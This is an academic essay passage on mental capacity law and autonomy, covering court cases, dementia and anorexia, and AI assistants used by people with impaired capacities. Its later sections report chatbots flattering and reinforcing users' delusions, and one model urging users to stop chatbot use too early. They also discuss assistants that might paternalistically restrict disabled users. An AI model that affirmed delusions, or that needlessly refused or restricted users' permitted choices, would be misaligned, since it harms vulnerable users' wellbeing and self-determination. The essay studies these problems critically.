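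Whether the woman understands her decision depends partly on whether she knows about her own difficulty. If she knows that she forgets her medication, she can set an alarm or ask a neighbor to call, and then decide whether living alone is worth the remaining risk. If she sincerely believes that she never forgets, she is wrong about a fact that matters to the decision, and so lacks understanding in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, even if everything she said about food and medicine was true. An assessor can't discover this from her confident account of herself and would have to compare that account with what she does in an ordinary week.

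### Anorexia and the values behind a refusal

A person may understand a decision and be able to carry it out, but base it on values that an illness has shaped. In 2012, Mr Justice Peter Jackson considered such a case, that of E, a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia who had almost stopped eating and was close to death. She didn't seek death, but above all she didn't want to eat or be fed, and she knew what would happen if she refused.

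Jackson found that E lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. He ruled that doctors could feed her by force. He recognized that this reasoning puts people with severe anorexia in a Catch-22, since by deciding not to eat they prove that they can't decide. Several months earlier, E had signed a document refusing such treatment, but Jackson concluded that she had probably lacked capacity then too.

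E arguably did weigh the information but gave one consideration overwhelming weight. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion because he fears damnation does the same, and few assessors would call him unable to weigh information. If he has capacity and E doesn't, it is hard to explain the difference by how they reason. The difference seems to be that E's fear is part of an illness and not her own in the way that his faith is his.

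Interviews with patients suggest that the problem is general. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart questioned ten young women with anorexia, who did well on the MacArthur interview. The women understood their illness and could reason about treatment, yet some considered being thin more important than avoiding death or disability. A better test of understanding would not have changed those results, because they already knew the facts.

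Some philosophers would add a test of the person's values. *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) gives a friendly, approximate reading of the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins's proposed test, in which capacity depends partly on whether a decision is a mistake from the perspective of the patient's "true self". This fits the usual reaction to E's case. But applying the test requires finding out what E's true self wants. Assessors might look at what she cared about before she fell ill, or whether she disowns her fear of food when she is better nourished. E had been ill since her teens, so she had hardly any adult life without anorexia for them to look at.

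Asking whether E accepts her fear as her own would not settle the matter either, since the illness may have produced the acceptance too.

AW's case shows how far assessors can disagree. She also had disordered eating, though her condition was much less severe than E's. In April 2025, hospital staff judged that she lacked capacity to decide whether to have a feeding tube. Christopher Ince, the psychiatrist whose evidence Henke relied on, thought that acute malnutrition had probably impaired AW's ability to weigh information while it lasted. But he also described her decisions not to eat as authentic and rational. In May, Henke found that she had capacity to decide about her treatment.

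### Margo and her earlier self

Someone with dementia may once have had clear values and since lost touch with them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about people's acceptance of their motives) discussed such a patient, Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student who visited her reported that she enjoyed music, painted much the same picture every day and read mysteries without keeping her place, and that she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she then gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

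Dworkin thought doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. On his view, we respect people's autonomy so that they can shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier decision has the authority of an autonomous decision and her present wishes do not. Letting her die would deprive her of pleasure but respect the life she had chosen.

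Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, rejected this conclusion in 1995. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their whole life a coherent shape, since many take life as it comes. People who sign such documents may also be wrong about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they could find out, they can no longer reconsider. Above all, the person who would die is Margo as she is now, who enjoys her days, and Dresser thought doctors should give priority to her present interests.

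Agnieszka Jaworska accepted more of Dworkin's emphasis on autonomy but disagreed with him about who is capable of it. In 1999 she argued that people with dementia may still be able to value things, even if they can no longer think about their lives as a whole. People who value something, rather than just want it, think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and their self-worth may depend on it. If Margo still values something, Jaworska would count her as capable of autonomy and say that others should help her act on that value if she can't work out how.

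Jaworska's test is better than Dworkin's for patients who have changed their minds, such as the man who had always opposed invasive treatment and then discovered he wanted the extra days. But it may not settle Margo's case, because she might enjoy painting without valuing it. If she only enjoys it, we must again choose between her earlier convictions and her present happiness.

If Margo willingly swallows an antibiotic because a nurse tells her it will make her feel better, she may understand enough to make that simple choice. But she doesn't remember the document and can't compare her present life with the one she planned. Her choice, judged by itself, supports treatment, but her life as a whole may support letting her die. Knowing more about what she was thinking when she took the tablet would not settle which should prevail. Odysseus faced a similar conflict when his sailors tied him to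 the mast, but once the ship had passed the Sirens he could look back and endorse his own plan again, which Margo will never be able to do.

### The argument against judging choices alone

The four kinds of case support a general argument:

1. A choice is autonomous only if the person understands it well enough and is sufficiently free of control, including control from within.
2. Judging a choice on its own means finding out whether it meets these conditions without assessing the person's general capacities, settled values or earlier life.
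3. For some people with impaired capacities, nobody can find this out without assessing those things.
4. So nobody can judge these people's choices on their own.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. CDM might refuse an ambulance in the same calm words whether or not her emotions had taken over. The woman with the brain injury gave the answers a capable person would have given. E's reasoning resembled a believer's, and Margo accepts a tablet much as anyone else would.

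Fogal and Schwan help explain why such cases are unusual. They point out that a specific ability, such as being able to kick a ball now, requires a general ability to kick and an opportunity to use it. When the man with gallstones explains his operation correctly, he shows that he has the general ability to understand it, so the assessor doesn't need to investigate further. Assessors therefore always rely on the person's general abilities. A short conversation is good evidence of these abilities in most people, but not in CDM or the woman with the brain injury.

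The argument does not show that decision-level and person-level autonomy are the same. Beck allowed that CDM could occasionally make a capable decision about her treatment, even though she couldn't manage her diabetes. Such a decision might meet all three of Faden and Beauchamp's conditions, but nobody could reliably identify it. In cases of fluctuating capacity and executive dysfunction, the problem is mostly one of evidence.

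Cases of anorexia and dementia are harder. Two people could know exactly what E was thinking and still disagree about whether her fear was an uncontrollable symptom or a value of her own. With Margo, they might disagree about how much authority her earlier life has over her present one. In both cases, whether the choice is her own may depend partly on facts about the rest of her life.

### Better tests of the same decision

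A defender of decision-specific assessment could say that these cases show only that the usual tests are poor, and that the professionals who interviewed the woman with the brain injury should have watched her cook dinner. The British Psychological Society has called for assessments to routinely include information about how well people complete important everyday tasks, with reports from occupational therapists and the views of relatives. Its neuropsychologists have also asked for all social workers to be trained in brain injury before they assess capacity.

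Observing the woman for a week is a good answer to the frontal lobe paradox because it could show whether she ate, took her tablets and knew when she had forgotten them. But it would be evidence about only one decision, whether to live alone, and a bad result wouldn't show that she was unable to vote or choose her friends.

Assessing a decision at the time it is made is a partial answer to fluctuating capacity. KZ's carers could do this because they could tell when he had lost capacity. Careful observation might reveal similar signs in other people. But in CDM's case, two experts looked for reliable signs over several months and concluded there weren't any.

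More observation would help least with anorexia and dementia, because assessors would still have to decide which values count. The defender could ask about those values as part of each assessment, as White recommends when the stakes are high and the assessor disagrees with the patient. Each assessment would still concern a particular decision, but it would require a good deal of evidence about the patient's life, as the better tests in this reply do.

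### Article 12 and supported decision-making

Disability rights campaigners have the opposite objection, that a person's abilities should not be assessed at all if a bad result takes away the right to decide. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. It also requires governments to provide the support they may need to exercise that capacity.

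In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted it strictly, concluding that governments must not use tests of mental capacity to deny anyone legal capacity. It argued that such tests discriminate against disabled people and that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind. It said governments should replace substitute decision-making, in which others decide based on a person's best interests, with supported decision-making, in which others help the person make and express their own decision. If supporters cannot discover what the person wants even after serious efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

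Support can include a simpler explanation, more time, or the company of someone the person trusts. AW had her support worker with her for one of her interviews with Ince. The experts who assessed CDM thought that her dogs soothed her and that a clear routine and fewer decisions would make her calmer. These changes might have improved her decisions more than another assessment would have.

P, the woman whose carers could not easily recognize her dissociation, is an especially good example. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipatory declarations and supporting P in her wish to protect herself* explains that she made clear when she was well that she wanted others to protect her during these episodes. Her wishes included a crisis plan under which carers might, for instance, follow her if she left the house. The judge declined to rule in advance, but the plan could still guide her carers.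 If they follow it, they override what P wants at the time to carry out what she decided earlier. Unlike Margo, P recovers between episodes and can change the plan if she regrets it.

The Mental Capacity Act already requires assessors to help people decide before concluding that they can't. The committee objects that if someone still fails the test after every practicable effort to help, other people must decide what is best for them. Those people have to consider the person's wishes but don't have to follow them.

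Even a complete ban on capacity tests would leave E's case unresolved. She did not want to eat, but she did not seek death either. If her supporters acted on her refusal, they would let her die. If they acted on the fact that she did not seek death, they might force food on her in the name of her own will. Article 12 requires respect for a person's "will and preferences", but here they conflict, and somebody would have to judge which belonged more to E. That judgment would be very similar to Jackson's, even if it were not called a test of capacity.

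Supporters can also become a controlling influence. Article 12 calls for safeguards against undue influence and conflicts of interest, but a helpful relative may steer a person without either of them noticing. A supporter has done well if the person understands the options better and could still choose one the supporter dislikes.

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court moved somewhat closer to letting people's wishes count when they lack capacity. It held that people who lack the mental capacity to decide about their residence and care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty (39 Essex Chambers, 2026). The case, a reference from Northern Ireland, concerned a proposed code that would treat people's current wishes and feelings as consent if they go beyond mere acquiescence. The ruling concerns the right to liberty and does not change the test in the Mental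 Capacity Act.

It gives some authority to choices that fail that test, which is roughly what Article 12's defenders want. Yet disability rights charities reacted with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*. They have good reason to worry, because the legal safeguards apply to people who have been deprived of their liberty, and someone whose consent counts is not considered deprived of it. A resident who says every day that she likes her care home may really like it, but she may also have adapted to having no alternative, just as Bari may have come to prefer the life her family allows her.

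### Fogal and Schwan's proposal to abandon capacity

Fogal and Schwan think doctors should stop using decision-making capacity, at least when working out who ethically should decide. Their argument starts from two invented patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are forty, with a history of moderate paranoia and mania, and each has an infected toe that doctors want to amputate. Both refuse, partly because paranoia makes them distrust the doctors. They understand and reason about their choices equally well. But if the infection spreads again, it will almost certainly kill Hansel, who is in poor health, while Gretel's doctors could treat her.

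Most people who accept the sliding scale would conclude that Gretel has capacity and Hansel lacks it. Fogal and Schwan agree that doctors should respect her refusal and override his, but they object to this explanation. Higher stakes don't in themselves make Hansel's decision less his own. They could do so indirectly, as with a poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bets are high, but nothing like that affects Hansel. Doctors override him for his own good, and by calling him incapable they hide this from him and perhaps from themselves.

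In their view, abandoning the sliding scale would not help, because both patients would pass any fixed threshold or both would fail it. Doctors also can't say that Hansel's decision is too lacking in autonomy to deserve any respect. Gretel's decision is no more autonomous than his, so they would have no reason to respect her refusal either, given that the amputation would be better for her.

Fogal and Schwan would therefore separate two questions that capacity combines. Clinicians would first measure how autonomous a patient's decision is on a continuous scale, using a validated test that doesn't take the stakes into account. They would then weigh the result against the patient's welfare, the patient's own values, the harm of imposing treatment, and fairness. If the decision scored above a threshold that most adults could reach, clinicians would have to follow it. Otherwise, they would still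 give it some weight. A doctor who overrode Hansel would have to record that his refusal was partly autonomous and that saving his life mattered more.

This is more honest, and it is the right approach for measuring autonomy because it keeps the patient's welfare out of the score.

But Fogal and Schwan have not yet built the measure, and it would face the same four problems. They expect it to draw on the abilities to understand, appreciate and reason, and scoring these with a number instead of a yes or no would not make the results more reliable. The woman with the brain injury might still score highly in an interview, and CDM's score would depend on when someone tested her. The young women with anorexia might do well because they reason clearly from values that their illness may have produced.

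Fogal and Schwan's proposal might also protect some people less than the present law does. Under the Mental Capacity Act, doctors who can't show that a patient lacks capacity must accept the patient's decision, however harmful it is. Under the proposal, patients just below the decisive score would have to rely on their doctors to weigh their refusal fairly against their welfare. Someone like Hansel would gain, because his refusal would be given some weight, but AW might lose, because Henke upheld her right to make bad choices without having to weigh their consequences against her autonomy.

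## AI assistants and users with impaired capacities

When assessing someone's capacity, judges and doctors can question carers or watch how the person manages for a week, but an AI assistant usually has only what the user types. To measure the assistant's effect on a user with impaired capacities, researchers would normally compare the user's choice with the one they would have made without the assistant, but this comparison does not work for some users.

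### The missing baseline

Suppose Grace, who is 26 and has an intellectual disability, wants to rent a flat. The tenancy agreement is twelve pages long and she can't follow it, so she asks an AI assistant to put it in simple words. It tells her that she must pay £700 on the first of each month, that she is committed for a year, and that the landlord can keep some of her deposit if she damages anything. She asks some questions, thinks about it overnight and signs.

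Without the assistant, Grace's mother would have read the agreement and told her to sign. Grace would have rented the same flat, so the influence effect is 1 − 1 = 0. Yet the assistant made a large difference, because Grace decided for herself instead of following her mother's instructions. If her mother had thought the flat too expensive, the effect would have been 1 − 0 = 1, as though the assistant had steered Grace into renting it. The score therefore depends on her mother's opinion of the flat. Y(0) is supposed to be what Grace would have chosen without the assistant, but she would not have reached a choice on her own.

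Researchers could instead randomly assign people like Grace to get an explanation from an assistant or from a trained support worker, then test how well each group understood the agreement.

Suppose Daniel, a teacher, is in the second week of his first manic episode. He sleeps two hours a night and plans to resign and spend his £30,000 savings on a recording studio. An assistant calls the plan visionary and drafts his resignation letter, which he sends.

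Daniel could have made this choice alone, but the baseline could be either what he would have done in the same episode without the assistant or what he would have done if he were well. The table gives invented figures for people like him.

| State and assistant | Share who resign |
|---|---|
| Well, no assistant | 2% |
| Manic, no assistant | 50% |
| Manic, assistant affirms the plan | 65% |
| Manic, assistant urges delay | 35% |

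People who use the affirming assistant resign at a rate 15 percentage points higher than unaided people in the same state, and 63 points higher than people who are well. Most of the 63-point difference is due to the illness, so only the first comparison isolates the assistant's effect. But the 50% who resign unaided are impaired too, so a small effect would not show that the assistant's users are governing themselves well. The assistant that urges delay also changes the rate by 15 points, but it moves people closer to what they would do when well.

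Nobody has real figures for such a table. The best evidence would come from an experiment that varied how a chatbot treats people with delusions, but Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, say this would be unethical. Researchers might be able to compare two cautious assistants, but that would not measure the harm of affirming delusions.

Asking Daniel whether he endorses his choice doesn't help while he is ill, because the mania may produce his approval. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), a recovered patient wrote that during his episode he had believed he "was thinking more clearly than ever". Looking back, he found it scary how dependent he had become on the chatbot's feedback. His later view deserves more weight, although his doctors, who had taught him about the limits of AI health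 advice, may have influenced it. Researchers can't get a later view like this from someone whose delusions never lift.

### The same measures applied to both

The table shows how Grace and Daniel would probably do on some other measures.

| Measure | Grace | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | Good on the points the assistant covered | Fluent, but wrong about his prospects |
| Perceived control | Perhaps low, because deciding is new to her | Very high |
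| Weight of advice | Undefined: she had no first estimate | Undefined: the advice matched his own estimate |
| Disempowerment potential | Mild or moderate, with high vulnerability | Severe |
| Endorsement | Yes, perhaps out of habit | Enthusiastic, perhaps only for now |
| Deciding without the assistant | Poor | Good, once he recovers |

Daniel mistakenly thinks the studio will make him rich within months. He could still correctly state his notice period and the price of a mixing desk, so a quiz about such details would miss his mistake. Grace's quiz should be based on the agreement she signed rather than on the assistant's summary. If the assistant left out a clause that raises the rent after six months, she could explain the summary correctly and still misunderstand the agreement.

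Weight of advice can't be calculated for either of them. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance would also exclude Daniel because the assistant only confirmed his first answer, even though the assistant harms him by confirming it.

A rating of disempowerment potential would do better with Daniel, provided the rater could tell that his expectations were unrealistic. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and they treat vulnerability as making disempowerment more likely. The rating might therefore be unfair to Grace, whose disability makes her easier to mislead but is also why she gains so much from an honest explanation.

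Grace's endorsement is worth having if someone asks for it carefully. In 1981, the psychologist Carol Sigelman and colleagues showed that many people with intellectual disabilities tend to answer yes to questions regardless of their content. An interviewer could ask Grace one day whether she wants to stay in the flat and another day whether she wants to move out. If she said yes both times, the interviewer couldn't rely on either answer.

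Tests of what people can do alone are the most misleading measure for users with impaired capacities. Grace would do badly without the assistant, but she never had the ability the test measures. A fairer measure would be whether she decides more for herself than she did a year ago. Daniel may be as capable as ever in three months, but with no job or savings, he will have fewer ways to carry out his plans.

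### Case reports

Journalists and some psychiatrists use the term "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. Most of the early evidence came from individual cases.

Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party. Over the following week he hardly slept and talked at length to ChatGPT. It told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and suggested how to promote his revelations. It also gave some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan. In the emergency department he turned down the antipsychotic olanzapine and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason.

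The full transcript makes this case unusually informative about what the chatbot did, but it does not show how much difference the chatbot made. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness. Weeks later, in a second hospital, he refused olanzapine again, and staff judged that he had the capacity to refuse it. He made the same choice both times, so an observer could not have told from the choice alone whether it was autonomous.

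*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job. As Munkholm and Østergaard conclude, the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. Drugs can't explain the episode, but a first manic episode often comes at about his age, and growing mania can itself make someone talk to a chatbot for hours.

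Other cases have similar complications. Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a thirteen-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur, whose parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and bouts of confusion, which can have a physical cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026) describes a nineteen-year-old who was already psychotic when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

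### Medical records and a company's estimate

Medical records can show how often doctors notice harm from chatbots. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that they found mentions in 126 patients' records, and that 38 of these patients seemed to have been harmed, including 11 whose delusions got worse. Some of the other patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

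A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), found 28 cases among 215,712 patients, or 0.013%. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off new ones in a healthy person in only three. Neither study shows that chatbots caused the harm, and both probably missed many cases because they relied on doctors asking about chatbots and writing down the answers.

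The best-known estimate of how many users are affected comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, whatever effect ChatGPT had on them, if any. Its figure therefore measures something different from that of Bergson and colleagues, who say the two converge.

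### Controlled tests and chat logs

Controlled studies have mostly tested the chatbots. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) sent 79 psychotic messages and 79 ordinary ones to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. Clinicians who did not know which version had written a reply judged whether it was appropriate. With the free version, the odds of an inappropriate reply were 43 times higher for psychotic messages than for ordinary ones. They were 14 times higher with GPT-4o and 9 times higher with GPT-5.

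Tests of single messages can miss a gradual decline. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks, so researchers should follow whole conversations. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) did this in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. They sent fifteen models the same thirty messages, one for each day, from an imaginary man, stressed, isolated and short of sleep, who slowly becomes psychotic. Four models never treated his condition as a possible illness, and six did only after three weeks. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognized it earlier but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot, while Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested one on day three.

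Newer models tend to be safer. 404 Media reported that in simulated conversations of 116 turns, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. But the simulated user's messages were scripted, so they stayed the same whether the chatbot flattered him or told him to see a doctor. Such tests can measure how an assistant behaves but can't show how it affects a person.

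Mehta and colleagues analyzed about 390,000 real messages between chatbots and nineteen people who had experienced delusions. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. In the researchers' statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades. Users had a stronger immediate influence on chatbots than chatbots had on users, but the users' influence halved in about half a turn, while the chatbots' took 0.8 of a turn. Chatbots also persisted in their own delusional statements for longer than users did.

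The model predicted users' messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages. We would expect this if chatbots influence their users, but it doesn't prove that they do. A sleepless night could make a user's next twenty messages more delusional, and the chatbot's replies would become more delusional in response. Most of the nineteen users came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they don't represent users in general.

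An experiment supports one part of the explanation. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), members of the public tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot made them more confident but no closer to the right answer. If agreement has this effect on people solving a puzzle, it could plausibly have a stronger effect on Daniel, though nobody has measured how much stronger.

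### Assistants as decision support

There is less evidence on whether assistants help people like Grace decide. In the largest relevant experiment, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either difficult texts or an AI model's simpler versions. Those who read the simpler versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the questions. Some of the texts were legal, but the participants were not chosen for having an intellectual disability. Grace might gain much more, because she understands almost nothing to begin with, or she might find the simpler version too hard as well.

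Some projects are designed for people with disabilities. *MTCAI* describes a tool that rewrites summaries of medical appointments for adults who may read below the level of an eight-year-old. A program in *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) begins with exercises on what a choice is and helps people plan their lives. Researchers compared the plans, worries and self-esteem of adults with Down syndrome before and after they used the program. This is a rare attempt to study person-level autonomy, although a comparison over time can't separate the program's effect from the effect of the attention people got while using it. The Australian disability service provider Life Without Barriers (2025) announced a pilot trial that will compare AI-supported health care with usual care for people with intellectual disabilities.

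None of these studies was designed to test whether people better understood a decision such as whether to sign a tenancy agreement. A trial could give people a real agreement and a week to consider it, randomly assign who explains it to them, and ask them to explain it back.

Users' accounts suggest both benefits and problems. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, one contributor used AI to get through a "wall of text" full of legal jargon. Another said that wrong answers led to irrelevant research and lost interest in the task.

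Older people are a different group, since most have no serious impairment. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews research on what they want from AI agents. Many prefer an agent that waits for them to ask, and those who like reminders to exercise insist on being able to switch the reminders off. In one study, older people on low incomes were willing to take an agent's advice about medication or seeing a doctor if the agent said the advice came from validated sources.

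An distinguishes four kinds of autonomy: making informed decisions, pursuing one's own goals, controlling the agent's settings, and using the agent responsibly among other people. The first belongs to the decision level and the second mostly to the person level. An found no studies of the fourth, which would cover topics such as how nursing home residents use agents around each other. An's proposed questions for measuring autonomy are mostly about how users feel, such as whether they feel able to direct the conversation. Someone in the early stages of dementia might feel fully in charge while a relative acted on the agent's reports. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* warns that people with dementia may come to depend on others to interpret and act on the output of such systems.

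### Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements about distorted behavior and significant harm as Article 5(1)(a), but it doesn't require manipulative or deceptive techniques, or proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. It would therefore be easier to apply than Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot that used truthful but relentless sales messages to get people with dementia to spend their savings.

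The AI Act's rule applies to groups of persons, whereas the Mental Capacity Act's test is whether someone can make a particular decision. Judging competence by group has a bad record, but the AI Act avoids that problem because it restricts companies and leaves the person's own right to decide intact. A broad category does less damage when it limits what others may do to someone than when it limits what that person may do. Grace, for example, can still sign any agreement she likes, and an assistant that explains it honestly isn't exploiting her disability.

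The Act can still leave people out. It takes its definition of disability from another EU law, which refers to long-term impairments. Daniel was well a month ago and may soon be well again, so a company could argue that his mania is not a disability. A rule about decisions would cover him, because only his state when he resigned would matter. The Act also uses the word "exploits", and a court would have to decide whether that covers an assistant that harms Daniel by flattering him as it flatters everybody else.

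### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient can't decide even with help, for instance because they are unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined sixteen studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' preferences correctly only 68% of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical model that would predict a patient's preference from what similar people say they want. Ten years later, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on the patient's own writings and past decisions.

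Suppose such a model predicts, with 90% confidence, that a man who has had a severe stroke would refuse a feeding tube. Even if the prediction is right, he has not made an autonomous choice, and a more accurate model would not change that. He intended nothing and understood nothing about the tube, so there is no choice to which Faden and Beauchamp's conditions could apply.

The prediction could still respect him as a person by continuing the life he had chosen, but whether it does depends on the evidence behind it. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has objected that predictions from group statistics give doctors the wrong kind of evidence. If the prediction is based on the fact that nine in ten men of his age would refuse, it contains no information about his own reasons. A prediction based on letters in which he explained why he dreaded such a life would have a better claim to reflect his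 values. A defender of the statistical model could reply that relatives also guess, and do so less accurately. That is a good argument about how often he would get what he wanted, but it concerns his preferences more than his autonomy.

He could also have asked his doctors in advance to follow the model's prediction. If he understood the model's error rate, that request would be an autonomous choice to delegate, and following the prediction would respect it.

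A model trained on a patient's old writings would favor the patient's earlier self. It would probably predict that Margo would refuse antibiotics, even though she enjoys her life now, and it would have been wrong about Jaworska's patient who changed his mind about invasive treatment. Someone like Grace can decide once she understands the question, so explaining it to her would be better than predicting her answer.

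### Assistants that infer impairment

If an assistant could recognize mania, it could stop praising Daniel's plan. *AI Psychosis* (2026) provides some evidence that this would work. It simulated conversations between language models and users with a history of delusional talk. The users' language became steadily more delusional, but much less so when the models adjusted their replies to a running score of how delusional that language was.

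Rare conditions are hard to detect without many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 999 wrongly, so most of the people flagged would be well.

How much this matters depends on what the assistant does next. A well person loses very little by getting a less flattering answer, but a novelist loses more if the assistant refuses to discuss her plot or tells her to see a psychiatrist. Sterna and colleagues criticize Claude Haiku 4.5 for intervening too soon. On 28 of the 30 days, it recommended that the imaginary man stop or limit his use, starting when his experiences were still mild. A real user might have responded by moving to a more agreeable chatbot.

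Grace faces a different risk. An assistant might infer her disability from her spelling and start to treat her as someone who shouldn't be deciding. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports a study in which AI models wrote stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. The characters with disabilities had more supervision and less say in decisions. An assistant that made the same assumptions about Grace might advise her to let her mother handle the tenancy agreement. Her spelling would also have revealed a diagnosis she didn't mean to share, and if the company stored it, a landlord or a court might obtain it.

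Doctors also infer impairment, but with more evidence than an assistant has. The staff who treated Shah and Morrin's patient barred him from using ChatGPT while he was ill. Shah and Morrin accept that the ban limited his right to receive information and that tension remained between his autonomy and his treatment. They defend it because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use and because staff kept the ban under review. The staff had examined him and spoken to his partner, and they could lift the ban when he improved. An assistant that guesses from a few messages has none of these safeguards, so it has much less justification for restricting anyone.

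Many of the benefits don't require guessing whether a user's capacities are impaired. An assistant could offer everyone a plain-language version of a contract and decline to call anyone's untested business plan visionary. It would still give Daniel his resignation letter, but it would also ask how he would pay his rent.

People who know that they may become ill could also give an assistant instructions in advance. After he recovers, Daniel might ask his assistant to remind him of his plan for staying well if he writes to it in the middle of the night about resigning, and to make him wait two days before he can cancel this instruction. The assistant would then be carrying out a decision he made when well, as P's carers do when they follow her crisis plan, and it would not need to diagnose him. But Daniel could open a different assistant that has no record of his instructions, whereas P's carers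 can follow her if she leaves the house.
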